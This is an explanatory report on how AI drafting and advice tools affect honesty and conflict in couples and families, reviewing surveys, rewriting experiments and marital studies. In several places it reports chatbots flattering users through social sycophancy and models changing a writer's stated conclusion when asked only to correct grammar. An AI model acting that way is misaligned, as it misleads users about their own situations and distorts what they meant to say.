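# How AI writing help changes honesty and conflict in personal relationships

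## What counts as AI help with personal messages, and how common is it?

AI help with personal messages means using a chatbot or a built-in writing tool to write, reword or interpret messages between partners, friends or relatives. For example, a man might ask ChatGPT to draft an apology to his sister after a quarrel, or a woman might paste in a text from her boyfriend and ask what he meant. Researchers study such cases as AI-mediated communication. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines this as communication between people in which an AI system modifies, extends or writes messages on behalf of one of them. When the paper was published, the main examples were autocorrect and Gmail's ready-made replies.

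The definition excludes conversations with AI companions or assistants such as Siri, because neither represents another person. It also excludes the algorithms that rank posts in a news feed, because they don't change any messages. Hancock and colleagues sort the cases that fit the definition along several dimensions. The useful ones for personal messages are how much of the text the AI changes, how far it acts without supervision, and whether it works for the sender or the recipient.

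Five kinds of help recur, and they differ in how much the AI decides.

| Kind of help | Typical request | What the AI decides | What the person still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested short replies | None; the options appear by themselves | The wording of a brief answer | Whether to tap it |
| Correction and tone changes | "Make this sound less angry" | How the sender's point comes across | The point |
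| Full drafts | "Write a breakup text" | Most of the wording, and often which reasons appear | The aim, and any edits |
| Interpretation | "What did she mean by this?" | The likeliest reading of someone else's words | How to respond |
| Advice | "Should I apologize or stand my ground?" | What to do | The words |

AI can help with the wording of a message or with the decision behind it. Someone who knows he is sorry and asks only for a better sentence has still decided for himself to apologize. If he instead asks whether to apologize and follows the answer, he has handed the decision to the AI, even if he types every word himself. Read strictly, the 2020 definition doesn't cover this kind of advice, because the AI doesn't write or change any of the message.

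In this report, softening means rewording a message so that it sounds kinder or calmer, whether or not the new version keeps the original complaint or request. AI writing help tended to sound agreeable even before chatbots. Hancock and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which suggested replies to text messages were overly positive, with phrases like "sounds great!"

When a chatbot drafts a whole message, it starts from one person's account. Suppose a woman types that her brother has missed their mother's birthday lunch again, that she is furious, and that she wants to send him something firm but kind. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict which words come next, then trained further to give answers people rate highly. It produces the message piece by piece, based on her account and the words so far. The result resembles what people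 tend to write, or to approve of, in situations like the one she described. The model cannot check whether her brother has missed the lunch before. He may have told their mother a week earlier that he had to work, or apologized last time and got no answer. The siblings may use "fine" to mean the opposite. None of this is in the prompt, and neither is anyone's tone of voice. Pasting in the whole exchange adds context, as does a chatbot's stored memory of earlier chats, but she still chooses what to share.

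In ABC News' *AI chatbots are helping people talk with dating partners* (2026), Jules White of Vanderbilt University suggests telling the chatbot to ask questions one at a time before it answers. Liesel Sharabi, who directs a relationships and technology lab at Arizona State University, advises describing both sides. She says this does not fully eliminate social sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to affirm the user's actions and self-image more than is warranted.

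### How many people use it

Pollsters have mostly asked about related uses of AI, such as emotional support, advice on "personal matters" or help with emails of any kind. The results are still useful as long as advice and drafting are treated separately.

The largest sample on advice comes from Pew Research Center, which is funded mainly by the Pew Charitable Trusts. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Among adults under 30, the share was one in five, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Emotional support can include comfort about an exam or an illness, so these figures are only indirect evidence of how many people seek advice about relationships.

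*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center and the university's polling unit, comes closer to measuring how common this help is. According to the university's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 internet-using US adults in May 2026 to find 1,000 who used AI for emotional or social purposes. Such users made up 27% of adults online, but this figure includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement. Of these users, 38% had asked in the past six months for advice on personal matters such as relationships, friendships or life choices, which is about one in ten adults online. When asked about difficult situations with other people, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice, or roughly one in seven adults online.

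One commercial poll is close to these numbers, and another is well above them. Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report* (2026), from a survey of 2,000 US adults in December 2025, puts relationship and family advice at 11%. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 US adult citizens in April 2026, found that 25% had ever got advice from AI on a personal matter, which could also include debt or work. Half said they would not consider it.

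The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports on an academic survey of 2,000 adults in Britain, conducted in December 2025 with funding from the AI Security Institute (a government body) and a public research council. Among regular users of language models, 31% had used them for personal and emotional support, including talking through problems and getting help with decisions. Of all respondents, 38% trusted such models for advice on personal relationships, though they had not necessarily asked for any.

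Figures for drafting are higher but less informative. In a July 2025 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, about a third of Americans said they used AI to help write emails, as Newsday reported. In YouGov's April poll, only 20% had ever used it to write an email to someone. The wording may explain much of the gap, since "help" can mean a grammar check. Neither question separates emails to family from emails to a landlord. Verasight's figure of 45% is even harder to use because it combines personal messages, emails and social media posts, and the report doesn't make clear whether the percentage is of all adults or only those who use AI.

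Among those in YouGov's sample who use AI to write, 45% had it reword particular sentences, 22% had it write whole documents or messages that they edited before sending, and 14% had sent AI-written text without editing it. The last figure was 8% in YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025), seven months earlier. The earlier survey included only about 450 people who used AI for writing, and the question also covers office documents, so the rise is weak evidence of a change in family messages. In the later poll, about 6% of all adults had sent unedited AI text.

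Reported figures for AI use in dating are high, but they come from weak sources. Institute for Family Studies' *How being ‘Chatfished’ has become the latest dating red flag* (2025) cites the dating company Match's finding that almost half of Gen Z Americans had used AI for dating advice, and the dating app Flirtini's finding that more than half of dating app users had used it to generate messages. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026) reports that the most common uses of AI in dating are drafting messages to matches and interpreting their replies, but it doesn't give a count.

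AI companies' records don't rely on users' memories, but the companies choose the categories. OpenAI classifies 9% of ChatGPT messages as "self-expression", which includes casual chat, personal reflection and relationship advice. That is more than double the share in August 2024. Anthropic examined a million conversations with its chatbot Claude and found that about 6% of users sought personal guidance, mostly on health and careers, according to Newsday.

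Perhaps one in ten US adults has asked an AI system about a relationship. Nobody knows how many have sent a partner or parent words that an AI system wrote.

### Why people ask a chatbot

For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, 21 of them Chinese, for 60 to 90 minutes each between June and August 2025. They recruited through social media posts and personal referrals, and took only people who had already sought a chatbot's suggestions for dealing with others. Interviews with such a sample can show why people seek this help, but not how common each reason is. The sample also misses everyone who tried it and disliked it, or never tried it.

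Most interviewees complained that friends and relatives simply took their side. Kelly (the names are pseudonyms) said her female friends would quickly conclude that the man was no good, when she wanted an outsider to analyse the quarrel. Others mentioned embarrassment. Jimmy felt he owed people a favour after asking for help, and Leon had noticed listeners growing impatient when he repeated himself. Many turned to the chatbot only after they had run out of ideas or been disappointed by other people's answers. They seem too optimistic about its neutrality, since 35% of those in the Elon survey who used AI for social or emotional purposes said it sometimes agreed with them too much.

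The interviewees also treated drafting and advice differently. They would gladly send generated text to a boss or a tutor because it was polite and free of errors. With friends, partners and parents, they disliked the "machine-like" wording and preferred to take the idea and phrase it themselves. Wan and Hwang call this second use AI-guided communication, as distinct from AI-mediated communication. If the preference holds more widely, surveys about drafting emails mostly measure use at work, and the figures on advice are a better guide to what happens between people who are close.

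People typically began by discussing the quarrel with the chatbot, including what had happened and what the other person might be thinking. They said this calmed them down, and they asked for a strategy or rehearsed the conversation only afterward. Richard, who is blind, had wanted to attend his grandfather's funeral, but his parents refused, and he thought they saw him as a burden. The chatbot suggested that they feared the grief would overwhelm him and worried about his safety in a crowd, and he became more willing to talk to them. This explanation may well have been right, but it was a guess based only on Richard's account of his parents.

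About half of the interviewees reported little or no effect on their relationships, and the other half reported an improvement. Those who felt most helped tended to use AI less over time, some because they had learned what they could from it and some because they feared depending on it. These findings reflect only the senders' views, since Wan and Hwang did not interview the recipients.

### Two worries and a hope

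The first worry is that AI help smooths over disagreements that people in a relationship need to work through. For example, a wife might want her husband to take on half the care of his ailing father. If she asks AI to make her message gentler, she might end up thanking him for all he does and saying she hopes they can find a balance. They may avoid an argument, but she is still doing all the work. Wan and Hwang's interviewees agreed that AI tended to recommend avoiding or calming conflict. Some were grateful, while a few suspected that this hid deeper problems.

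The second worry is about trust and perceived authenticity, meaning how much a recipient believes a message expresses the sender's own thoughts and feelings. The dating coach Carey Gaynes told the Associated Press, "You're using a voice that isn't yours." Some people seem to expect disapproval. In a June 2026 YouGov poll, 9% of US adults, and 18% of those under 30, said they had hidden how much they use AI from a partner or family member. Yet most of Wan and Hwang's interviewees took another person's use of AI as a sign of effort. One of them, Kelly, nearly cried when she learned that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her. All of the interviewees had used AI in the same way themselves, so they were likely to be lenient.

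Whether AI wrote a message is a separate concern from whether the message is honest. A breakup text worded entirely by AI can be perfectly honest, and people have long written evasive messages without help.

In contrast to both worries, some hope that AI will help people finally say what they mean. In *Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life* (Haupt, 2026), Stanford University psychiatrist Nina Vasan says she has seen people use AI to set boundaries they had never been able to put into words. Maggie, one of the Chinese interviewees, found ChatGPT more straightforward than the reserved manner she was used to, and said it encouraged her to say what she wanted. If her experience is typical, AI help brings complaints into the open, which is the opposite of the first worry.

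In a 2025 Pew survey that ABC News cites, half of US adults expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships. In 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked people about their own lives. Few said chatbots affected their relationships, and the most common answer was that chatbots neither helped nor hurt.

Opinion polls cannot settle the matter, and much of the experimental evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which people judge an imagined situation instead of one from their own lives. *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026) describes one in which participants imagined a text from a friend. Some read that the friend had written it alone, others that AI had helped, and others that another person had helped. Researchers assign these versions at random, so they can attribute a difference in the ratings to beliefs about authorship, and the method is good for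 answering that narrow question.

The experiment reveals little about the first worry because it gives everyone the same words, so it cannot show how AI changes them. It also tells participants that AI was involved, which senders in real life often leave unmentioned. And participants have no history with an imagined friend, whereas a wife of twenty years knows how her husband writes and has her own reasons to forgive him or not. Vannoy and colleagues note that the imagined scenarios mostly show harm to the sender's standing, while studies of people actually messaging each other with AI suggestions have more mixed results, including faster exchanges and sometimes more cooperation. Those live studies observe real behaviour, but only over a short exchange, and it may take months to see whether a couple has resolved a quarrel.

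## How does AI help change what people say to each other?

AI help usually makes an angry message calmer. Whether the message still includes the complaint depends on the AI model and on what the sender tells it. Few studies cover couples or families, and most use chats between strangers, political paragraphs or public comments.

### Suggested replies

The first experiments on live conversation tested suggested short replies. For *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues recruited 219 pairs of strangers from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each pair had to agree by text chat on the three best ways for the site to improve how it handles unfairly rejected work. A typical chat lasted about seven minutes and contained 21 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person, independently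 of their partner, to chat with or without replies suggested by Google's system. Participants didn't know whether their partner had suggestions or which messages their partner had tapped rather than typed.

Suggested replies made up 14.3% of messages, and people who had access to them sent about 10% more messages a minute. The researchers also wanted to know how using these replies affects a partner's opinion of the sender. They couldn't just compare people who used them often with people who used them rarely, because someone who often taps "sounds great!" may be agreeable anyway.

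The researchers used a method called instrumental variables. They compared people whose partners had suggestions with people whose partners had none. Because the groups were assigned at random, the partners' personalities should balance out. The researchers then divided the difference in ratings by the difference in how much the partners used suggestions. To take invented numbers, suppose access raises the share of replies tapped from suggestions by 20 percentage points and the partner's rating by one point. The estimated effect is then one rating point for every 20 percentage points of use.

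This method works only if access to suggested replies affects the other person solely through the replies people tap. It would fail if, for example, seeing cheerful suggestions also made people type more cheerfully. The data partly support this assumption, since people who saw suggestions did not type significantly more positive messages of their own.

Estimated this way, a partner's actual use of suggestions raised ratings of how cooperative the partner was and of affiliation, meaning warmth and closeness. Recipients, who had no suggestions, also typed more positive messages themselves. The estimates are imprecise, and the direction of these effects is more certain than their size. People who suspected their partner of using suggestions rated that partner lower, although their guesses matched actual use only weakly.

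In Hohenstein and colleagues' second experiment, 291 pairs received Google's suggested replies, only positive suggestions such as "I like it", only negative ones such as "No you are not", or none. Negative suggestions made conversations more negative than positive suggestions or Google's did, but Google's did not make conversations significantly more positive than having none. The groups hardly differed once the researchers removed the suggested replies people had sent from the transcripts, which means the change came from those replies and not from merely seeing the suggestions.

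The lack of a clear gain from Google's suggestions isn't surprising, since in the first experiment they raised the positivity of a person's messages by only 0.026 on a scale from −1 to 1. The pairs were also on the same side against the website and had nothing to forgive each other. A wife who has just written three paragraphs about money might not respond warmly if her spouse taps the suggested reply "I like it".

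### Rewriting takes out the anger

A chatbot can change much more than a one-tap reply can, because it can rewrite the whole message. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) gave tweets, online comments and other messages to four small, downloadable language models. The main prompt was "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." People had already rated the originals for qualities such as politeness and toxicity (roughly, hostility). Software trained on such ratings then scored the messages before and after polishing.

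The software kept only 42% of its ability to rank the comments by hostility after Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had polished them, compared with 94% after Alibaba's Qwen3-14B had. Llama had changed 36% of the text and Qwen only 10%. Across all the models and requests, hostility faded in proportion to the amount of rewriting.

Llama's polishing changed mild comments little but made the most hostile fifth far calmer, so the software could hardly distinguish the two groups. The model removed swearing from 82% of the messages that had any, and exclamation marks from 71%. Retraining the software on polished text recovered only 39% of the lost information about hostility, so most of that information had disappeared rather than taken a form the software hadn't been trained on. If human readers lose it too, a husband might be unable to tell whether his wife is briefly annoyed or has had enough. But he would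 have more information about her than the software had about these writers, and he could ask her.

Chen and Chen also told models to preserve exactly how angry, polite or distressed a message sounded, but this did not reliably work. One model kept the tone but changed almost nothing in the message, and the instruction had no effect on another.

Human readers also notice a change in tone. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's paragraph, bullet points or bare rating of agreement, and the person could edit it. About 10,000 other people read both kinds of paragraph without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, readers rated the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points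 friendlier and 3.7 points less angry, but also 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions.

Rewriting doesn't always make a text more pleasant. Calm messages seemed more distressed after Llama polished them. *CLEAR* (2025), an evaluation of how language models rewrite argumentative texts, reports that the models made the English texts more negative and one set of German texts more positive. Argumentative writing may contain little open anger for a model to remove, which could explain part of the difference from Chen and Chen's results.

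### An angry text and two rewrites

In an invented example, Nora finds out that her husband, Ben, lent his brother $4,000 from their joint savings two months ago and never told her. She types an angry text and asks a chatbot to make it nicer. The table shows her text and two rewrites she might get.

| Version | Line | What it tells Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "You gave your brother $4,000 of our savings." | She knows about the money and the amount. |
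| Original | "You hid it from me for two months!!!" | The secrecy is part of the complaint. |
| Original | "I'm so angry I'm shaking." | This is serious. |
| Original | "You're a liar and he's a leech." | She despises them both, at least tonight. |
| Original | "Not another cent leaves that account unless we both agree." | She wants a say in any future loan. |
| Loses the complaint | "I noticed our savings are a bit lower than I expected." | She may not know where the money went. |
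| Loses the complaint | "I know how much your brother means to you, and I love how generous you are." | If she does know, she seems to approve. |
| Loses the complaint | "Money has been making me a little anxious lately." | The problem is her anxiety, not anything he did. |
| Loses the complaint | "Could we look at our budget together soon?" | She wants to talk about spending, with no hurry. |
| Keeps the complaint | "I found out that you lent your brother $4,000 from our savings." | She knows about the loan and the amount. |
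| Keeps the complaint | "You kept it from me for two months." | The secrecy is part of the complaint. |
| Keeps the complaint | "I'm very angry about it." | She is angry, though he can't tell quite how angry. |
| Keeps the complaint | "From now on, I want us both to agree before money leaves that account." | She wants a say in any future loan. |
| Keeps the complaint | "Can we talk tonight?" | She wants an answer soon. Her own text didn't ask for one. |

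If Nora sends the version that leaves out the complaint, Ben can agree to look at the budget without mentioning his brother. He may think the loan is still a secret. The other version drops the insults but keeps the loan, the secrecy and the demand. It also changes "gave" to "lent". "Gave" suggested that the money was gone for good, while "lent" implies that the brother will pay it back, which Nora may not believe. The insults may have been unfair, but they also showed how badly Ben had hurt her.

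Both rewrites are calmer than the original and both are about family money, so measuring hostility or topic would hardly distinguish them. Chen and Chen found that polishing left the topic and general sentiment of messages almost intact, but a message can keep both and still lose its specific complaint. In one of their examples, Llama turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", removing the insult and any suggestion that a person will be to blame.

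### Does the complaint survive?

None of these studies counted how many complaints like Nora's survive a rewrite. Several did examine whether AI help changes what a text argues.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they liked, and about half of those relied on it to write much of the text. Essays that took no side were 68.9% more common among these heavy users than among people without a chatbot. But the researchers randomly assigned only access to the chatbot, not how much participants used it, and those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

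The same researchers also had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, which avoids this problem because the students had already written down their views. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models sometimes changed a conclusion. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". The corrected version dropped "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages.

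When asked for general revisions, the models also cut pronoun use by 40% to 60%, whereas students revising their own essays barely changed it. That could matter more in a quarrel than in an essay, because replacing "you hid it from me" with "there was a lack of openness" removes the accusation.

These results seem to conflict with those of Röttger and colleagues, whose writers came across as more extreme with AI help. In their study, though, the AI always had the writer's opinion, even if only as a number. In the study on money and happiness, people could ask for an essay without saying what they thought. If this explains the difference, Nora's complaint is more likely to stay in the message if she states it in her request than if she asks for a nice way to bring up money.

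Tools that clean up abusive posts have had a similar problem. *Text Detoxification* (2025) describes an earlier system that removed abuse effectively but kept little of the original meaning. The paper also presents a model trained both to remove abuse and to preserve meaning. It did better than the systems it was compared with, so a text can be made calmer without losing its point.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) studied live conversation between people who disagreed. They put 711 Americans into small chat groups to discuss topics such as immigration and gun control over four three-minute rounds, and people could switch groups after each round. Some received no help, while others received suggested messages from OpenAI's GPT-4o. These messages either argued only for the user's own opinion or also acknowledged the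 other members' views and looked for common ground.

The conciliatory suggestions made conversations more positive and made people with different opinions more likely to share a group. Suggestions that pressed the user's own view did not increase this mixing. An on-screen instruction to be cooperative did not increase it either, and improved the tone only slightly.

Only 6.4% of participants changed their position at any point, so the disagreement remained. The researchers measured the messages' tone, politeness and toxicity, but not whether they made the sender's position clear. Their published examples suggest that people sometimes only hinted at their disagreement or left it out. One conciliatory suggestion, for a user who opposed stricter immigration requirements, began by calling children's safety key, then added that "supporting migrants can enrich our community in meaningful ways too".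 A reader could guess the user's side from this, but a user who sent it would not have said that the rules should stay as they are. Another suggestion for a user with the same position mentioned "balancing empathy with robust safety measures", which someone on either side could have written.

Without AI help, people wrote less positively the further their views were from the rest of their group's, so their tone gave some hint of how much they disagreed. The AI's conciliatory suggestions largely removed this link. Huq and colleagues see this as a benefit because it kept people talking, and it probably was for strangers with twelve minutes to discuss gun control. But a couple deciding what to do with their savings account may need to know how far apart they are.

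Another trial found that AI rewriting mostly preserved writers' line of argument. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, Li, Bae and colleagues (2026) asked 550 people to reply to social media posts that cast doubt on vaccines. (Counterspeech means replying to objectionable content instead of removing it.) Some wrote alone, some wrote with a chatbot from the start, and some wrote a draft that the AI then rewrote. The researchers compared 291 of these drafts with the final versions. Nearly all relied on logic or statistics before and after, but the AI made them longer and more detailed. The AI seems to have helped these writers make a point they already had, although this is a rough test, because a message can keep using statistics while its claim changes.

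Senders could notice that a complaint is missing by comparing the draft with what they meant, but most don't change much. Röttger and colleagues asked people to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and people edited it only 23% of the time, usually with small changes. Warning them about particular distortions made no reliable difference. In the chat groups, people sent 96.3% of the suggestions they used without editing them. Someone writing to a husband or a sister has more at stake than a paid participant and may read more carefully, but may also be upset and in a hurry.

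### Do messages grow alike?

In Li and colleagues' vaccine trial, people whose drafts the AI rewrote rated their messages as more effective than people who wrote alone did (6.16 against 5.69 on a seven-point scale), but less authentic in tone (5.74 against 6.28). Ratings of whether the message expressed the writer's real thoughts fell significantly only among people who wrote with an ordinary chatbot from the start. The writers judged their own messages, so the figures don't show whether readers would find them more persuasive or less genuine.

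AI rewriting can remove much of the style that identifies a writer. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, used a program that identifies authors from habits such as word choice and punctuation. Choosing among 50 candidates, it picked the right author for 81.5% of personal blog posts, but for only 15% after a small language model had rewritten the posts to be clear and professional. Results for workplace emails were similar, and two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash, had nearly as large an effect. Correcting only grammar and spelling reduced the program's accuracy far less. Most of the drop remained when the AI was asked to preserve the writer's voice, although the meaning of the posts stayed close to the original.

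AI help changes what people say partly by making different people's texts more alike. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that the complexity of writing on several online platforms varied less after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the change, but the same paper found that AI rewriting removed stylistic clues to a writer's personal traits while keeping the core meaning. In a study by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy chatbot users' essays were also much closer to one another in content than essays people wrote alone.

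AI help also makes writers seem more alike to readers. In the British study, it made the least confident writers seem 18.3 points more confident, but those who already seemed confident gained only 2.6. That may be welcome in a political paragraph, but hesitation can be part of the message in an apology. With AI help, a nervous brother and a glib one might send their sister much the same text.

A sister has more clues than the software does about whether a message came from her brother. She knows his jokes and how he usually apologizes, and a rewritten message may still mention things only he would know. Malik and Awan did not test whether people who know a writer can still recognize him in rewritten messages.

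Using AI for advice seems to affect a person's voice less than using it for drafting. In the essay experiment, people who relied heavily on the chatbot said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone. Those who only consulted it, for information or comments, felt as much ownership of their voice as people without a chatbot and wrote essays that were about as varied as theirs. But they had chosen to use it lightly, so they may already have cared more about their own wording. Wan and Hwang's interviewees also preferred their own wording with friends and family.

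## Do close relationships need open disagreement?

Couples usually do better to disagree openly when one of them has a serious complaint and the other can do something about it. When the problem is small or nobody can fix it, keeping quiet often does them little harm. The evidence comes mainly from psychologists who film couples discussing a disagreement and question them again months or years later. Unlike most experiments on AI messages, these studies involve real partners with real grievances. But researchers can't assign couples to argue or keep quiet for years, so they can't be sure that the way couples argued caused what came later.

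### Arguing now, happier later?

For *Marital Interaction and Satisfaction* (1989), Gottman and Krokoff filmed couples for 15 minutes while they discussed a continuing disagreement. The main results come from 25 couples in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, whose marriages had lasted 24 years on average. Observers sorted what each spouse did into categories such as criticizing, joking or making excuses. Both spouses also filled in questionnaires about their satisfaction with the marriage, and again three years later.

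The table shows some of the correlations between what people did while being filmed and how satisfied they were. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no relationship. In the last two columns, a positive number means that satisfaction tended to rise more, or fall less, among couples who showed more of that behavior.

| Behaviour on film | Husband's satisfaction then | Wife's satisfaction then | Husband's change over 3 years | Wife's change over 3 years |
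|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband disagrees or criticizes | −0.67 | −0.64 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Wife disagrees or criticizes | −0.49 | −0.51 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Husband disagrees in a neutral tone | −0.38 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Wife disagrees in a neutral tone | −0.27 | −0.33 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Wife agrees, approves or jokes | 0.51 | 0.58 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| Husband is defensive | −0.34 | −0.35 | −0.31 | −0.29 |
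| Husband stops listening or responding | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.36 | −0.23 |
| Wife stops listening or responding | −0.66 | −0.49 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

Gottman and Krokoff found that couples who disagreed and criticized more were less happy at the time, but their satisfaction tended to improve. When wives agreed and joked more, both spouses were happier at first but less happy later. The researchers suggest that keeping the peace can leave important conflicts unresolved.

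The rows on neutral tone are the most relevant to softened messages. Disagreement was associated with later improvement even when the speaker didn't sound angry, so anger may not be what helps.

Some kinds of confrontation showed no such benefit. The researchers counted commands, put-downs and complaints of being wronged as "stubbornness", separately from disagreement and criticism. They found no significant link between stubbornness and later satisfaction, although they describe it as harmful.

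### The statistical objection

Woody and Costanzo (1990), in *Does Marital Agony Precede Marital Ecstasy?*, argued that the improvement was probably a statistical artifact. Suppose a couple fills in the questionnaire during the worst week of their year. They score low, and they also argue a lot on film. Three years later they will probably score closer to their usual level, even if the arguing did nothing for them. The researchers would then record that a couple who argued a lot became happier.

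Two features of the study make this more likely. Gottman and Krokoff picked the happiest and unhappiest couples from a larger group of 52, and extreme scores are the most likely to reflect an unusually good or bad week. They also measured change by subtracting the first score from the second, which doesn't correct for where a couple started.

The table shows why the objection is plausible. Most of the behaviours linked to unhappiness at first were linked to improvement later, as we would expect if the result were an artifact. This was true even when wives withdrew by no longer listening, which Gottman and Krokoff regarded as harmful. Defensiveness is an exception. It was linked to unhappiness at first and to decline later, but its links with change were too weak to rule out chance.

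Gottman and Krokoff defended their approach in a reply titled *Complex Statistics Are Not Always Clearer Than Simple Statistics* (1990). Their original article also gives them some support. They had calculated change a second way, adjusting for each couple's starting satisfaction, and in the Illinois sample the two measures correlated at 0.97. This implies that starting satisfaction explained only about 6% of the variation in change. A return to normal of that size would produce a correlation of roughly 0.16 between husbands' criticism and their later improvement, compared with the actual correlation of 0.50.

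The defence is weaker for the paper's most provocative advice, that wives should express anger and contempt. That advice rests on results that combine the Illinois couples with 30 younger couples from Bloomington, Indiana. In the Indiana sample, the two measures of change correlated at only 0.68, so starting satisfaction explained about half of the variation. The link between wives' contempt and their own later improvement was already weak, at 0.27.

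The research has other weaknesses. The researchers left out two Illinois couples who divorced, so if arguing had ended either marriage, the results would not show it. More than a third of the Indiana couples did not take part in the follow-up. The researchers also calculated over a hundred correlations from about 25 couples, so some would look strong by chance.

Several studies in the 1990s, including one by Karney and Bradbury (1997), also found that criticism or pressure to change was associated with relative gains in satisfaction. Many others found the opposite, so researchers began to ask which kinds of conflict help, and when.

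### Being direct and being kind

A complaint can be gentle without being vague, though people often treat the two as the same. In *What Type of Communication during Conflict is Beneficial for Intimate Relationships?*, Overall and McNulty (2017) separate how direct people are from how cooperative they are. A direct person names the problem and the change they want, while an indirect person hints at it or plays it down. Either can be cooperative, meaning warm or conciliatory, or oppositional, meaning critical or demanding.

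Any combination is possible. In this invented example, Priya wants Tom to stop looking at his phone during dinner.

| | Cooperative | Oppositional |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "I miss talking to you at dinner. Could we leave our phones in the hall?" | "Put that phone away. You ignore me every single night." |
| Indirect | "You're so funny when we get talking over dinner!" | "Don't mind me, I'm used to eating alone." |

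Both direct versions tell Tom what to change. The compliment may please him without making him think of his phone. The remark about eating alone might make him feel guilty, but he would still have to work out what Priya wants.

*Regulating Partners in Intimate Relationships* (Fletcher and colleagues, 2009) tested how well these approaches work. The researchers filmed 61 couples as each partner tried to get the other to change something. Right after the discussion, the couples rated how successful it had been. Every three months for the next year, they reported how much each partner had changed.

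Direct approaches, whether kind or harsh, seemed fairly unsuccessful at first. But they predicted more change over the following 12 months, according to the partners who had been asked to change. People thought conversations that took a cooperative, indirect approach had gone well, but these did not predict any later change.

Direct talk can feel worse at first because it tells a partner that they are falling short. In related work, Overall and Fletcher (2010) found that people whose partners tried harder to change them felt less valued over the following six months. A hint spares the partner this feeling but leaves out information. Tom can't tell from a compliment that Priya is unhappy, how much the problem matters to her, or what would fix it.

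Gentleness can also disappoint the person who makes the effort. In a study of couples' daily interactions, Overall, Sibley and Travaglia (2010) found that partners were less likely to notice cooperative, indirect attempts to change their behaviour, and did not change it. The people who made these attempts then felt less valued and less close. They had presumably held back some irritation to protect their partner's feelings, without being appreciated for it.

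The year-long results modestly favour kind directness over harsh directness. Both predicted that the person asked to change would report changing. Only kind directness predicted change that the person asking also noticed, and only when that person was a woman. If Priya snaps at Tom, he may believe he is putting his phone away more often while she sees no difference.

The sample was only 61 couples, and they chose how to raise problems. People may be more direct about problems that are easy to fix, such as phones at dinner, and more hesitant about a partner's drinking. If so, some of the extra change would come from the kind of problem rather than how people raised it.

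### Who is criticizing whom

Harsh words can mean different things depending on which partner uses them. Overall (2018) examined 322 discussions in which one partner wanted the other to change, and followed the couples for a year. When the partner who wanted change was more critical or demanding, the other came to see them as more committed and rated the relationship more positively over time. When the partner being asked to change responded in the same way, the one who wanted change came to see the relationship less positively.

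Both effects were stronger among people who had doubted their partner's commitment at the start. If a man is unsure whether his wife still cares, her anger about the marriage may reassure him that she does. But if he answers in the same tone, with insults, she learns that he isn't willing to do anything about the problem and may be discouraged.

An AI system may not always help by making messages calmer. Removing the sneer from a defensive reply would probably help, but removing the anger from a first complaint might remove a sign that the sender still cares about the relationship. The message could also say so in words.

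### When blame helps and when it backfires

McNulty and Russell (2010) found that the effect of harsh talk depends on how serious a couple's problems are. They observed couples in problem-solving discussions and tracked their satisfaction over time. Among couples with minor problems, those who more often blamed, commanded and rejected each other saw their problems grow and their satisfaction fall. Among couples with serious problems, the same behaviour predicted more stable and satisfying relationships.

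The likely explanation is that a serious problem gets worse if nobody deals with it. Blame hurts, but it can force a couple to confront what is wrong. A minor problem might have gone away by itself, so harshness over it hurts the couple and does little good. McNulty told Live Science, in *Tough Love*, that if a partner rarely behaves badly, "it's better to sort of look the other way".

McNulty and others found that couples with minor problems became more satisfied when they explained bad behaviour charitably, for example by blaming a stressful week. Couples with severe problems became less satisfied when they did this, because the problems kept getting worse. *Can Negativity Save a Failing Marriage?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, explains that looking for excuses can lead couples to overlook important issues. Similarly, when someone asks a chatbot what a partner meant,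 a kind interpretation may settle a small misunderstanding, but it could also help them ignore a pattern of bad behaviour.

None of this proves that blame works better than a calm, specific request. Some couples who rarely blame each other state their complaints politely, while others never mention them. If silence is what harms couples with serious problems, couples who blame each other could do better on average than those who rarely do, even if blame isn't the best way to speak up.

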